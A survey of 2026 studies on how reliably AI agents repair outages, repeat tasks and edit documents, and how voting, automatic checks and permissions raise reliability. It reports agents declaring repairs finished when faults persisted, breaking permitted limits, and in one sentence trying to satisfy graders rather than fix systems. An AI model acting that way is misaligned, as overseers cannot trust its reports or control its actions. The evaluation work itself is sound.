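- **Safety gate.** The grader restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, then checks that the fix is still in place. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

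An agent has to pass both. The grader doesn't use an AI judge. For every task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted fix passes and that doing nothing fails.

The researchers ran ten models three times on each task at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in total. The best configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort level. The paper's summary gives its pass rate as 64.3%, but the task-by-task results work out to 60%. Averaged over all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the two weakest models, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3, each passed about 26%.

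Service recovered in 2,129 of the 3,000 trials, but 990 of those failed the safety gate. Counting recovery alone would have put the success rate at 71% instead of 38%. The paper's counts don't match exactly across analyses, so the finer breakdowns are approximate.

### Correct fixes that still failed

Agents usually found the right place to start, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the episodes with a usable record, they carried out every action in the reference solution. Of the episodes in which they did so, only 59% passed and the other 672 failed.

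About half of these 672 failed only the outcome gate, because the agent declared the job finished before the system had recovered. Sometimes a restart was still in progress or a backlog was still clearing. More often the fault had done damage that the agent hadn't cleaned up, such as duplicate records. Most of these systems didn't recover during the three minutes of grading, so waiting a little longer would have helped in only some cases.

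Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent had spoiled its own repair. In 145 episodes, it moved the maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it corrected the size of a pool of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. The checks are hidden from the agent, so it may not have known about every limit it broke.

Agents that kept working for longer had worse results. Those that made no further changes after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made more. Fu and colleagues also compared agents within the same task. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that took at least five, by 20 percentage points on average. Extra changes may have broken working repairs. But some agents probably kept working because they could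 see that something was still wrong, which would explain both the delay and the failure.

More reasoning didn't help much either. Among the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest. The 95% interval for this 4.6-percentage-point gain is −4.8 to +13.8, so there may be no gain. The average cost of an attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

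### Repair with and without a correct diagnosis

Clark and colleagues built SREGym, a set of 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. The agent had to explain each failure first and then repair it. Some agents repaired more failures than they correctly diagnosed. Each problem ran with and without background noise, which consisted of brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program restarting or a few lost network packets.

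| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis (quiet / noisy) | Successful repair (quiet / noisy) | Both (quiet / noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

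Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses for every agent, because agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the noise they were investigating. Repair rates fell less, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. Stratus is an agent designed for site reliability engineering that can undo a failed repair and try again.

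Agents still did better when they had diagnosed a failure correctly, repairing 68–89% of those failures compared with 22–62% of the ones they had misdiagnosed. They made some of the repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis by applying a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom. In other cases, the agent saw that the failure persisted and revised its diagnosis. Customers benefit just as much from these repairs, but engineers may learn nothing from them about how to prevent the next outage.

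Agents' repair rates on SREGym are probably higher than they would be under Incident-Arena's rules. SREGym's grader checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, but according to Fu and colleagues, it doesn't check whether the repair survives a restart or whether the agent went beyond what it was authorized to do.

Agents also did much worse on 13 new problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28.2% of the new ones. One new problem simulates a failing disk that occasionally returns read errors. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application every time, and neither proposed examining the disk.

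### Wrong actions after correct diagnoses

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the step from diagnosing a failure to choosing a repair. Its benchmark, R2Act, has 302 recorded incidents from a demonstration online shop. The model must name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose one of seven operations, such as restarting a service or raising its memory limit, and specify the target. Qi and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families.

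With a retrieval system to supply relevant information, the five models identified the right service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, its repair was invalid 39.5–62.0% of the time. In about two-thirds of the invalid repairs, the model chose the wrong operation.

These figures may overstate how often the models would have chosen badly in practice. All five models scored zero on the 96 of 302 incidents that involved faults in the name system services use to find one another. A valid plan had to name the connection to be repaired, and the models' plans often left it out. Without those 96 incidents, Qwen's share of valid plans would rise from 48% to 71%. Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that received the true diagnosis and looked up an action for it. The rule produced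 a valid plan in only 59.9% of incidents, almost the same share as the best model, so the correct diagnosis evidently doesn't contain everything the plan requires.

Qi and colleagues then carried out Qwen's plans on a live system, where all 146 valid plans restored service. They counted only plans that were on their list, so the result doesn't show how many of the others would also have worked. Another weakness is that R2Act creates its faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disrupts a system on purpose. Clark and colleagues object to benchmarks built this way because the only true repair is to switch the tool off.

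### Database repair by agents and administrators

DBA-Bench has the clearest comparison between AI agents and people. Its 106 scenarios use live PostgreSQL databases that keep serving queries while the agent works. A repair counts as a safe pass if the agent breaks no safety rule and either the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone. Chen and colleagues tested six systems built on general-purpose models and two specialised database agents that used GPT-5.5.

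Across 848 automated runs, the AI agents diagnosed the problem in 32.7%, fixed it in 19.6% and fixed it safely in 12.4%. More than a third of the successful fixes were unsafe. The agents fixed the problem safely in 19.6% of runs on easy scenarios and 7.6% on hard ones. Human administrators scored 93.4%, so faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the agents' low scores.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap since July. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 454 faults in the database systems PostgreSQL and MySQL. The model scored 56.2 out of 100, ahead of Qwen3.8 Max with 44.9. The repair counts for 70% of the score and a written report for 30%, so the scores are not success rates. A repair that exactly restores the database's normal speed earns 80 of the 100 repair points, so an agent that did this every time and wrote perfect reports would score 86. Zhao and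 colleagues also selected cases that a reference agent found difficult.

Many of GPT-6 Astra's failures resembled those in Incident-Arena. In 56.2% of the GPT-6 Astra cases that Zhao and colleagues classified as errors, the database worked again but remained more than 20% slower than normal. The agent had usually dealt with the main cause but had not sufficiently checked that the whole workload was back to full speed.

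Being able to test a repair seems to matter. Two specialised agents, also running on GPT-6 Astra, each wrote a report that another model call turned into a repair script, with no chance to try the script and revise it. Both scored about 20. They also differed from the better agent in other ways, but being unable to check the effects of a repair is an obvious handicap.

### Faults that overlap

On most benchmarks, an agent handles one incident and then stops. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) tested agents on looking after a live application for 90 minutes, with about 60 faults arriving in the first hour. On average, about six faults were active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. Nobody told the agent when a fault had begun. It woke every two minutes, read the alerts and had up to 110 seconds to act. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes before the test software removed it.

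For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for grouping the right alerts together, another third for then locating the cause, and the last third for repairing it in time. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, from an agent that combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with the Kimi K2.5 model. Almost all of that score came from grouping alerts and locating causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, and one agent scored about 26 without repairing any.

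A simple program that used no AI model scored 33.5, the second-best result among methods that used Kimi K2.5 or no model. It matched each type of alert to a scripted action, such as restarting a service or returning it to its previous version. Some methods made matters worse. One agent using Kimi K2.5 left customers with about 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened.

The low repair rate is weak evidence about the best agents. Tian and colleagues used only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for their low price, and the time limits were very short. In one run, Claude Code tried two useless changes and a patch that the system blocked. It then made the right repair by returning a faulty service to its previous version, but the fault expired two minutes later, before the repair could take effect. Real outages don't usually end on their own, and fixing one in twelve minutes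 would often be a good result for an engineer.

Agents did better when they had fewer faults to repair. The same simple agent repaired 50% of faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten and less than 1% in the full test. In the shorter runs, faults also stayed active until the end, so the agent had more time for each one. Having fewer faults and more time probably both helped.

### Missing knowledge or poor judgement?

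Fu and colleagues conclude that agents' main difficulty is knowing when to stop, but their data only partly support this. In around two-thirds of the failures, the agent never made the whole correct fix, so it still had something left to find or do.

But many of those failures do involve poor judgement about when work is finished. On the 12 tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the fix in 595 episodes and declared 549 of them complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. An engineer who fixed one fault and then watched the service under normal traffic would often notice the second.

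A small experiment suggests that an agent may accept very little evidence that its repair worked. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had solved the problem after a single test change to the database happened to succeed before the fault returned. The experiment covered only one model configuration and an unusual fault, but real faults can also come and go.

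Other failures look more like missing knowledge, or at least a failure to use it. The clearest case is the agents that never examined a failing disk. Extra checks at the end would have shown that the problem persisted, but not where to look.

A third possibility is that the agent can't see the information it needs. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a coding agent's work on database incidents in a live system. Five of the incidents were caused by operations that interfered with one another, and in all five the agent lacked access to some of the information it needed. It found the cause by guessing, releasing a new version of the software and correcting itself when the guess proved wrong, so each wrong guess took a full release cycle. A better model might guess correctly more often, but the company could also give the agent better access.

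Some agents in these tests also tried to satisfy the grader instead of repairing the system.

### What small task sets can show

The tests differ so much in their models and conditions that their scores can't be read as a trend.

| Test | Models | What counts as a repair | Best repair result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym (May 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% |
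| R2Act (July 2026) | Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families | The plan is on a list of valid plans | 60.3% |
| DBA-Bench (July 2026) | Eight systems, two of them using GPT-5.5 | The database recovers and no safety rule is broken | 17.9% |
| SRE-Marathon (September 2026) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | The service recovers before the fault expires | 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena (October 2026) | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Service recovers, and the fix is lasting and within limits | About 64% |

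Incident-Arena tests the strongest models and uses the strictest checks, but it has only 20 tasks, 13 of them in the same chat application. GPT-6 Astra averages 59%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 74%, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 39% to 69%. The test therefore can't establish which model is better at repairs, let alone how either would do on a particular company's systems.

Adding tasks would improve the estimates much more than adding trials, as Fu and colleagues recommend. Under Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula, running the same 20 tasks an unlimited number of times would reduce the standard error for GPT-6 Astra at one effort level only from about 9 percentage points to 8. Using 80 tasks would halve the 9-point error.

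Fu and colleagues could still learn how agents fail from a small set of tasks, because they could examine thousands of attempts in detail. A small set can also show that an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed three of the tasks in all 15 attempts and four of them in none. In one of those four, three faults combined to make sending messages slow, and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired them 87% of the time. On a task where messages failed during a compliance check, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 87% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 20%. A company whose outages mostly resembled one of these two tasks could find one model dependable and the other nearly useless, whatever their average scores.

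## Experiments that repeat or vary the same task

An agent that repairs an outage today may fail on the same outage tomorrow, and an average score over many tasks doesn't show this. In several 2026 experiments, researchers measured this inconsistency directly by giving agents the same request several times, rewording it, making the agents' tools fail, or having models edit one document repeatedly. Models that usually succeeded once did noticeably worse when they had to succeed every time.

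### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded every request in five ways, injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. An AI model read the records to find rule violations and judge how serious they were.

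The results feed into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much of its usual success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the wording of the request changes |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
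| Safety (2) | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. For each task, testers take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². They then average the results over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of five runs on one task, four of five on a second and none of five on a third. The tasks score 1, 0.36 and 1, so the agent's outcome consistency is 0.79. The third task scores 1 because the metric measures how consistently the agent gets the same outcome, even if that outcome is failure. Of the two hypothetical agents that both average 90%, the predictable one would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

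Calibration compares confidence with results. Testers sort tasks into groups by how confident the agent was. In each group they take the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate, ignoring its sign. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and gets 75% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 50% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, so the agent scores 1 − 0.13 = 0.87.

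An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reviewer decide which jobs to check. For example, an agent could report 90% confidence on every job and get 90% of them right. To guide the reviewer, its confidence must also discriminate between successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

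### What improved over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. This score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The components changed by very different amounts. Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models. Rule-following also improved clearly. The newest models broke far fewer of τ-bench's rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a problem for any company that wants an agent to handle refunds.

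Consistency between runs did not clearly improve. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order, and on GAIA their use of computing resources varied a lot. Outcomes differed even with deliberate randomness turned off in the models that allow it. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can lead an agent to act differently.

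Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company can therefore trust an agent's average confidence more than it could two years ago, but it can't necessarily rely more on the agent to identify its own bad work.

Most models still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed. Many were more sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different results. Because customers phrase requests differently, a company that tests only one phrasing per task will probably overestimate its agent's reliability.

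Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can attempt a task in more ways. The formula may also contribute, because it counts a model that always fails as fully consistent. If a weak model fails a task five times out of five, and its successor succeeds four times out of five, outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Most companies would still prefer the successor. Agents may therefore have become better at succeeding repeatedly even if their consistency scores stayed flat, and pass^k is a better measure of that progress.

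The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and uses an AI judge to assess safety. The choice of metrics and the way they are combined are partly subjective. For example, taking the same steps every time helps an auditor but may be undesirable in creative work. Turning off randomness may also have made some models look more reliable than they would be at their most accurate settings. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

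### Would enough capability make the measure redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the four dimensions of reliability are independent of raw capability and need their own measure, although some people object that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Their main evidence is that models which had become much more accurate still gave different results on repeated runs, did worse when tasks were reworded and often failed to detect their own failures.

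The objection is correct for an agent that never fails, since that agent is perfectly consistent, and it gets stronger as agents approach that point. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a true outcome consistency anywhere between 0.64 and 1, but one with an average of 99% must be between 0.96 and 1. Even at 99%, the average doesn't show how serious the remaining failures are or whether anyone could recognise them in advance.

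### ShellBench: three attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* has newer models and far more runs. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit that supports an open-source personal assistant, led its development. It tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. The tasks are personal errands such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, although some, such as reconciling freight charges, resemble office work. The agent typically has to search through nearly 200 files, some out of date, and passes only if it meets every criterion.

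GPT-6 Astra had the best average, succeeding on 62.5% of single attempts. Over three attempts at each task, it completed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times. If it had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task and the attempts were independent, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%.

The gap shows that its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It succeeded in all three attempts on about 49% of tasks, failed all three on about 25%, and had mixed results on the remaining 26%. This pattern is closer to that of the predictable agent than to that of the erratic one. But three attempts are too few to establish that a task is safe, and it would probably fail some of the 49% on a later attempt.

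Results for other models bear on the objection about capability:

| Model | Single attempt | All three attempts | Share of successes on tasks completed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
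| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

Stronger models repeated more of their successes, but among models with similar average scores, the higher scorer wasn't always more consistent. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lower single-attempt score than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but completed slightly more tasks three times out of three.

The same data show why outcome consistency is misleading on its own. GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.77 on Rabanser and colleagues' formula. GPT-6 Luna's published scores imply a value between 0.73 and 0.86, so it may well be more consistent than Astra, mostly because it fails so often.

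Changing the harness affected pass rates less than changing the model did, but the effect on a single model could still be large. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in a harness called Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code.

### Failures that come from the grading

Some of the failures in ShellBench would matter little to a user. One task asks the agent to pick a restaurant for four people with different diets, budgets and schedules, and to name the files that determined the choice. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. In 331 attempts, the only fault was a missing file name. When the researchers dropped the criteria about naming sources and spotting outdated information from most of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's overall score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

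The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models under test, and its grading was inconsistent too. When it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading makes an agent look more erratic than it is, because two equally good pieces of work can get different marks. Human annotators also overturned 16 of the 80 failing verdicts they reviewed, compared with 12 of 198 passing ones, so the judge may have been too strict. Anyone who measures consistency with a model judge should first have it grade the same work several times.

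Other failures were more serious. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% broke a safety criterion, for instance by revealing private information. On the freight task, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. However, the safety figures partly measure whether an answer is complete, because an agent can fail some safety criteria by not mentioning a point.

### Simple questions asked in several ways

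Agents may fail repeatedly because professional tasks are hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that difficulty with a Google test of 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models answer in a single turn without tools, so no harness affects the result.

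The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They solved an average of 85.8% of families, or groups of related versions of a question, when they had to answer every version correctly in repeated runs, and the best model solved 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once in four attempts, so they were able to solve the families they failed, but not consistently.

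Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. This could matter for agents that read scanned forms, charts or computer screens, although none of the questions tests a whole office task.

These figures don't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general, because an original question was included only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts. The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* distinguishes tests designed to discover faults from tests designed to estimate reliability, which need a sample that matches the intended use. Humanity's First Exam is the first kind of test. It provides strong evidence that a model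 can solve a problem and then fail on a near-identical one, but weak evidence about how often a company would see this happen.

### Damage over a long chain of edits

In office work, an agent's output often becomes the input for its next job, so an undetected error can stay in a document for months. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft measured how quickly such errors build up. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and code.

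The method needs no answer key. The model makes a change and then, in a fresh session, reverses it. In one case it splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. A program written for each type of document compares the original and the result by meaning, so it doesn't penalize changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but heavily penalizes changing it to 800 g. Ten of these round trips make a chain of 20 edits.

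After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Chains with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

Severe errors, defined as losses of at least 10 percentage points in a single round trip, caused more than 80% of the damage. The models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then ruined a large part of the document in one, so a manager who spot-checked a few edits could easily conclude that the model was safe. The leading models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, and a wrong figure is usually harder to notice than a missing page.

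Scores after two edits were a poor guide to scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48% and 64% respectively after 20. The damage also did not follow the simple compounding formula. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost the same proportion on every round trip as on the first, it would have kept 72% of the content instead of 81%. This is probably partly because the damage was concentrated in certain documents, as errors were in other long tasks.

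Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 60% on those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the model's input raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Letting it use tools lowered its score slightly, from 71.5% to 68.3%, although the harness was basic and a better one might have helped.

The type of document mattered most. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code without loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. So programmers' good experience with these models doesn't by itself justify trusting them with earnings statements.

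The test is harsher than much office work in one respect, because nobody looks at the document between edits. Its results are also out of date. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and newer models may do considerably better. A company can check newer models by running the same experiment on copies of its own files, asking an agent to make a series of changes, reverse them and compare the result with the original.

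## Raising reliability with repeated attempts, checks and escalation

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, networks resend lost data, and computer memory corrects flipped bits. A company can try something similar with an agent that gets 90% of cases right. How well this works depends mainly on whether the agent's failures are random and whether anything can detect them.

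### Retries and voting

Retries can help when an agent fails at random, but not when it always fails the same tasks. They also require a trustworthy check to identify failed attempts. Without one, the company can run the agent several times and use the most common answer. If three independent runs are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Five runs raise the chance of a correct majority to 99.1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, cites an early example in which voting among 40 answers raised the score of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

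Voting doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails. Suppose an agent fails 5% of tasks every time and succeeds on the rest 94.7% of the time, for an average of 90%. A vote among three runs raises the average to 94.2%, but no number of runs can raise it above 95%. Real agents can gain even less. GPT-6 Astra's failures on ShellBench were so concentrated in the same tasks that it succeeded at least twice in three attempts on only about 64% of tasks, compared with 62.5% for a single attempt.

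Voting can also make results worse. If an agent is right 40% of the time on a task and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority of three runs is right only 35% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that with more runs, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of tasks on which the agent's most common answer is correct. They analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. Voting still did better than a single answer, which was right only about 27% of the time, because the wrong answers often differed from one another.

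Voting among repeated answers can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested a small Qwen model on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting among 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. Current agents are much stronger than the models in these two studies, so the percentages probably don't apply to them, but voting will still lower the chance of a correct answer on any task where their most common answer is wrong.

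A company might therefore accept an answer only when the runs agree, but agreement can be weak evidence that the answer is right. On the questions where the runs of Bahuguna's Qwen model agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-4.1 on similar questions.

Using several different models helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If N voters' errors have average correlation ρ, the voters are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Together they were right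 on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Varying the instructions may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each run a different strategy for competition mathematics, but this did not solve the problem of shared mistakes.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as the amount of a refund. It doesn't suit board presentations, because each run will produce a different one. The vote has to happen before any run sends money or changes a record.

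ResolveAI, which sells agents for handling computer incidents, combines several runs in this way. In November 2026 it reported its own test of SRE-1, a small model trained to find root causes, on 49 difficult incidents. A single investigation passed 38.8% of the time. Five combined investigations matched the strongest general model it tested, at a lower cost. This is evidence that repeated runs of a small model can replace a larger one. However, the announcement doesn't include a pass rate for the combination, so the result isn't evidence that either approach is dependable.

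### Automatic checks

An automatic check can send suspicious work to a person. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 refunds and gets 9,000 right. A checker catches 80% of the failures but also wrongly flags 10% of the good work:

| | Flagged for review | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Wrong refunds | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All refunds | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

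People review 17% of cases, and 2.4% of the accepted work is wrong, down from 10%. That is still well short of two nines (99% reliability). To cut the error rate in accepted work to 1%, the checker would have to catch about 92% of failures. For 0.1%, it would have to catch about 99.2%.

False alarms matter more as agents improve. If the agent got 99% of refunds right, the same checker would still flag 10.7% of them, and about nine in ten of the flagged refunds would be correct. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may start approving everything.

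The company could instead have the agent retry flagged cases and send a case to staff only after three flagged attempts. The results depend on how the agent fails, even if the checker's own mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next:

| Agent and number of attempts | Cases people review | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent, one attempt | 17% | 2.4% |
| Erratic agent, up to three attempts | 0.5% | 2.4% |
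| Predictable agent, up to three attempts | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Retries eliminate nearly all the review work for the erratic agent without letting more errors through. But they double the predictable agent's error rate, because the checker has three chances to approve each wrong refund by mistake. A company that keeps retrying until an answer passes the check could accept nearly all of that agent's hardest failures.

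If a second checker were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would cut the error rate in accepted work to about 0.5%, but people would then review about 27% of cases. If it missed the same failures as the first, it would only add false alarms. Kohli's results suggest that a second AI judge would often miss some of the same failures. A rule in ordinary software, such as one that compares the refund with the original payment, is more likely to catch failures the first checker missed.

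### Splitting work into small verified steps

Checking each step can stop an error before later work depends on it. If processing an invoice takes four steps and an agent gets each one right 97.4% of the time, about 90% of invoices end up correct. If a check after each step catches 80% of the errors and the agent then corrects them, that share rises to about 98%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move in four stages:

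1. It gave GPT-4.1-mini the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discarded answers that were longer than about 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused.
3. It collected more answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning position to a fresh call to the model.

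If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³). At p = 90%, this is 99.86%, and voting takes fewer than four answers on average. At p = 99.9%, roughly the model's accuracy when its answers were short, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. By this formula, voting raises that model's chance of completing a million steps without an error from almost zero to 99.9%, and the system did solve the puzzle without an error.

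The lead in votes an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per step. Putting more actions in each step is much more expensive, because two runs rarely produce exactly the same long sequence of actions. The model's errors weren't fully independent. Its first two answers were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding confused answers reduced this problem.

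The experiment is strong evidence that a fallible model can carry out a very long procedure when every step is easy and someone has supplied the strategy. It is much weaker evidence about professional work, where the agent often has to decide what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be split into easy steps. Some tasks also contain a few steps that a model usually gets wrong, as in the Checkers Jumping puzzle, and voting on those steps could make the result worse.

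Splitting office work has had mixed results. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, dividing tasks among several agents lowered the success rate. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared four ways of dividing one kind of tax work, from coarse to fine. The study was a pilot with artificial failures, and it presents its result only as a possible rule of thumb for similar tax workflows.

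### Restricting what an agent can do

Permissions can reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes, but they don't make the agent more accurate. A payment tool can block any refund larger than the original purchase, even if the agent approves it, but that limit won't stop a smaller refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

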